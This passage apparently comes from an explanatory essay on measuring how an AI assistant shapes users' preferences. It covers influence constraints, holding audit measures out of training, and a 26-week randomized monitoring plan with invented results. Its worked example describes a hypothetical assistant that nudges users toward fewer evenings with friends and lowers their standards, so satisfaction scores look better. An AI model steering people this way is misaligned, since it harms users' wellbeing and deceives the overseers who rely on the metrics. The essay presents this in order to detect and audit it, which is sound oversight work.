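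Knight's model has not been tested on people, and evidence from an actual service suggests that more accurate recommendations needn't narrow what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) describes an experiment on 8.5 million Netflix users in which better recommendations increased engagement and moved viewing from the biggest hits to moderately popular titles. This doesn't refute Knight, because the experiment didn't measure satisfaction over years, and an audience can watch a wider range of titles while each viewer watches a narrower one. People also differ in how much novelty they want. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) argues that more novelty can stop helping some users, or start to harm them, while averages across users still look good.

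*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) proposes exploring by offering something risky next to something popular. In its model, a patient platform loses little engagement this way, and users discover more that they value. In Anwar and colleagues' model, however, one very tempting item can stop people from choosing anything better. The assistant could therefore suggest an unfamiliar evening out next to a familiar one, but not next to another hour of chat. It should also experiment only when recommending things like films and restaurants, and give its best answer to questions about medicines.

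### How much influence to permit

An assistant that isn't allowed to change people at all can't teach them anything, but without limits it can talk them out of wanting whatever is hard to provide. In *Constructive Alignment*, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran propose a compromise in which the system pursues its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, but only through policies that meet five constraints.

| Constraint | Formula | What it would require with the tenant |
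|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Σ γ^t·D_coh(t) ≤ ε_coh | Don't keep setting her wish for a quiet night against her wish to be a good friend |
| Reflective endorsement | D_refl ≤ ε_refl | Looking back at the end, she doesn't strongly prefer another course that was readily available |
| Bounded influence | Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every step | Her preferences stay close to what they would have been under a chosen baseline policy |
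| Epistemic integrity | E[error(t+1)] ≤ error(t) | She doesn't become more mistaken about facts that affect what she wants, such as rents |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | None given | The less certain the assistant is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open |

D_coh measures conflict between the layers of a person's preferences, from passing wants to lasting values, and γ gives later conflict less weight. D_refl measures regret, and Δ(t) is the distance between the person's average preferences at time t under the assistant and under the baseline policy. The remaining symbols are limits that the designer sets.

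Reflective endorsement, like scoring people by their final standards, is vulnerable to an assistant that changes those standards, so it depends on bounded influence to limit how far the assistant can move them.

But the formula for bounded influence has some odd results. Suppose one assistant lowers the number of evenings a user wants with friends by one a week for two weeks, after which she recovers. That uses 2 units of the budget, B. Another permanently lowers it by a tenth of an evening a week, which uses 2.6 units in 26 weeks and 5.2 in a year. The slight change counts as worse because it lasts, and a lasting love of opera would be penalized in the same way. Kanwal and Tran introduce δ_max to limit the speed of change, but it limits the size of the gap, so an assistant could move her the full distance in the first week and keep her there. Limiting how much the gap grows from one week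 to the next would be closer to their aim. Because the formula compares averages, a policy equally likely to make her want more company or less could also appear to have no influence.

Epistemic integrity is easier to test. The company could ask tenants how likely they think they are to find a better flat within three months, and see how many do. If people who put their chances at 10% succeed 40% of the time, they are too pessimistic. Comparing them with people who don't use the assistant would help show whether the assistant is responsible. The constraint covers only factual errors, so the assistant could still discourage a tenant by choosing which true things to tell her.

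Kanwal and Tran leave open how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, regret and distance, where to set the limits and which baseline policy to use. They suggest that a teaching system might use a human tutor as its baseline. They accept that comparing someone with how they would have developed alone gives the wrong answer if they were becoming addicted. They have run no experiments, so for now a company can use the constraints as a checklist but not as a training method. They also argue that the requirements should grow with a system's influence, so an assistant that talks to someone every evening should meet stricter requirements than a currency converter.

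### What to monitor but never train on

The company should keep some measurements out of training and reserve them for auditors. If it trained the assistant to increase users' evenings with friends, the assistant might pester them into dinners they don't enjoy, or persuade them to count a phone call as an evening out. The number of evenings would then no longer be independent evidence of how people live. The company should also keep ratings of Maria, the fictional woman who sees a friend once a month, out of training, because an assistant could teach users to rate her as they used to.

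Keeping a measurement out of training gives up information that might have improved the assistant, and it is hard to do completely. If engineers build forty versions and launch the one with the best audit result, they have still optimized the assistant for the audit. To limit this, a separate team could hold the data and tell the engineers only whether a version passed. If a version fails, the engineers also need to know roughly why, so the auditors should test the repaired version on new people and with some new questions.

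### A monitoring plan for 26 weeks

Suppose the assistant is already running and 8,000 new applicants agree to take part in a study. Chance decides which half gets the assistant at once and which half, the holdout group, waits 26 weeks. Everyone answers the same questions before the draw and again at weeks 1, 4, 12 and 26. The early surveys catch first impressions and fading novelty, and the later ones catch changes in habits and standards. The questions cover:

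- life satisfaction, from 0 to 10;
- how satisfied Maria must be, and how satisfied Tom must be, whose story says only that he wakes up cheerful most mornings;
- weekly hours of paperwork and chores, and evenings spent with friends in the past four weeks;
- how many evenings with friends in four weeks would be enough.

The ratings of Maria and Tom are a check on how people use the scale. Both should rise if people are marking more generously in general, but only Maria's should rise if people have come to expect less friendship.

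The company sets its thresholds before the study starts. If the assistant group has at least 0.5 fewer evenings with friends than the holdout group at week 26, the company stops releasing updates and investigates. If the number of evenings people consider enough is lower by 0.3, auditors read a sample of conversations. If Tom's ratings differ by 0.2, nobody draws conclusions from the satisfaction ratings until the auditors have corrected for the change of scale. Except in emergencies such as a rise in suicidal crises, only the week 26 results count for these decisions, because six measures at four dates give 24 comparisons, and about one of them would look statistically significant by chance even if the assistant had no effect.

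The table gives invented results, as the assistant group's average minus the holdout group's.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 | Week 12 | Week 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Tom's rating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Maria's rating | 0 | 0 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| Weekly hours of paperwork and chores | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Evenings with friends | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
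| Evenings considered enough | 0 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.6 |

At week 26, the holdout group averages 4 evenings with friends and considers 4 enough. The assistant group averages 3.2 and considers 3.4 enough.

The auditor starts with the people who stopped answering. At week 26, 3,200 people in the assistant group reply but only 2,800 in the holdout group, so the holdout group has lost 400 more. If the other missing people are alike in both groups and the extra 400 never saw a friend, including those 400 would lower the holdout average from 4 evenings to 3.5. Even under this extreme assumption, the assistant group's average of 3.2 is lower. The gain in satisfaction is less secure. If the missing 400 were two points more satisfied than the rest of their group, the gain would shrink from 0.3 to 0.05.

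The scale checks come next. Tom's ratings are the same in both groups, so there is no sign that assistant users rate more generously in general. They have probably become more satisfied, perhaps partly because they save time on paperwork. A company that looked only at satisfaction would stop here and consider the assistant a success.

But the loss of 0.8 evenings is past the threshold. Assistant users are 0.8 evenings short of what the holdout group considers enough but only 0.2 short of what they themselves now consider enough, so their lower standards hide three quarters of the loss. Their higher rating of Maria fits this explanation, since her monthly visit now seems less lonely to them. The number of evenings may have started to fall before the standards did, but the difference at week 4 is too small to be sure.

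The company now stops its updates, and the auditors read conversations from users who have consented. Suppose they find that the assistant often says "you've earned a quiet night" to people who are hesitating over an invitation. The company can remove this habit for a random half of the assistant group and compare the two halves twelve weeks later. If the evenings recover only in that half, the habit was probably a cause. If they don't, the auditors should ask what people did with the time. Parents who heard about every invitation and chose to spend the evening with their children may not have lost anything.

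### What the plan costs

Paying 8,000 people £12 an hour for five ten-minute surveys would cost about £80,000 if nobody dropped out. A smaller study would be cheaper but less precise. If satisfaction varies between people with a standard deviation of two points, 3,000 answers in each group give a margin of error of about 0.1 points. With 300 answers in each group, the margin is about 0.3 points, as large as the gain in the example.

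People in the holdout group may lose interest, or use a rival's assistant while they wait. If 30% of them used a rival's assistant and it affected them in the same way as the company's, a measured loss of 0.8 evenings would mean a true loss of about 1.1. Forbidding rival assistants would be hard to enforce and would drive more people out of the study, so the company should instead ask participants whether they use one.

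The plan also requires the company to learn more about people's private lives. It needs to know how many evenings they spend with friends, but not the friends' names. It can store the answers separately from their accounts. Conversations are harder to protect because they mention friends who never agreed to any study. Auditors should read only as many conversations as they need, with names removed, and people should be able to refuse to have theirs read and still take part.

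Making people wait could deprive them of help. The company should exempt anyone who needs the assistant because of a disability or an urgent health problem, and let the others leave the holdout group whenever they like. If the early surveys show a large benefit, the company will face pressure to give everyone the assistant, but in the example, a study that ended at week 4 would have detected the saved hours without the lost evenings. Asking 4,000 people to wait half a year is easier to defend when several million others already use a product whose slower effects nobody has measured.

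The comparison ends after week 26, when everyone who waited gets the assistant, even though in the example the gap in evenings doubled between weeks 12 and 26. To extend it, the company could pay volunteers to wait another year. Those who accept will probably be the people who want the assistant least, so the company should choose at random whom to ask, then compare everyone it asked, including those who refused, with everyone it didn't ask.
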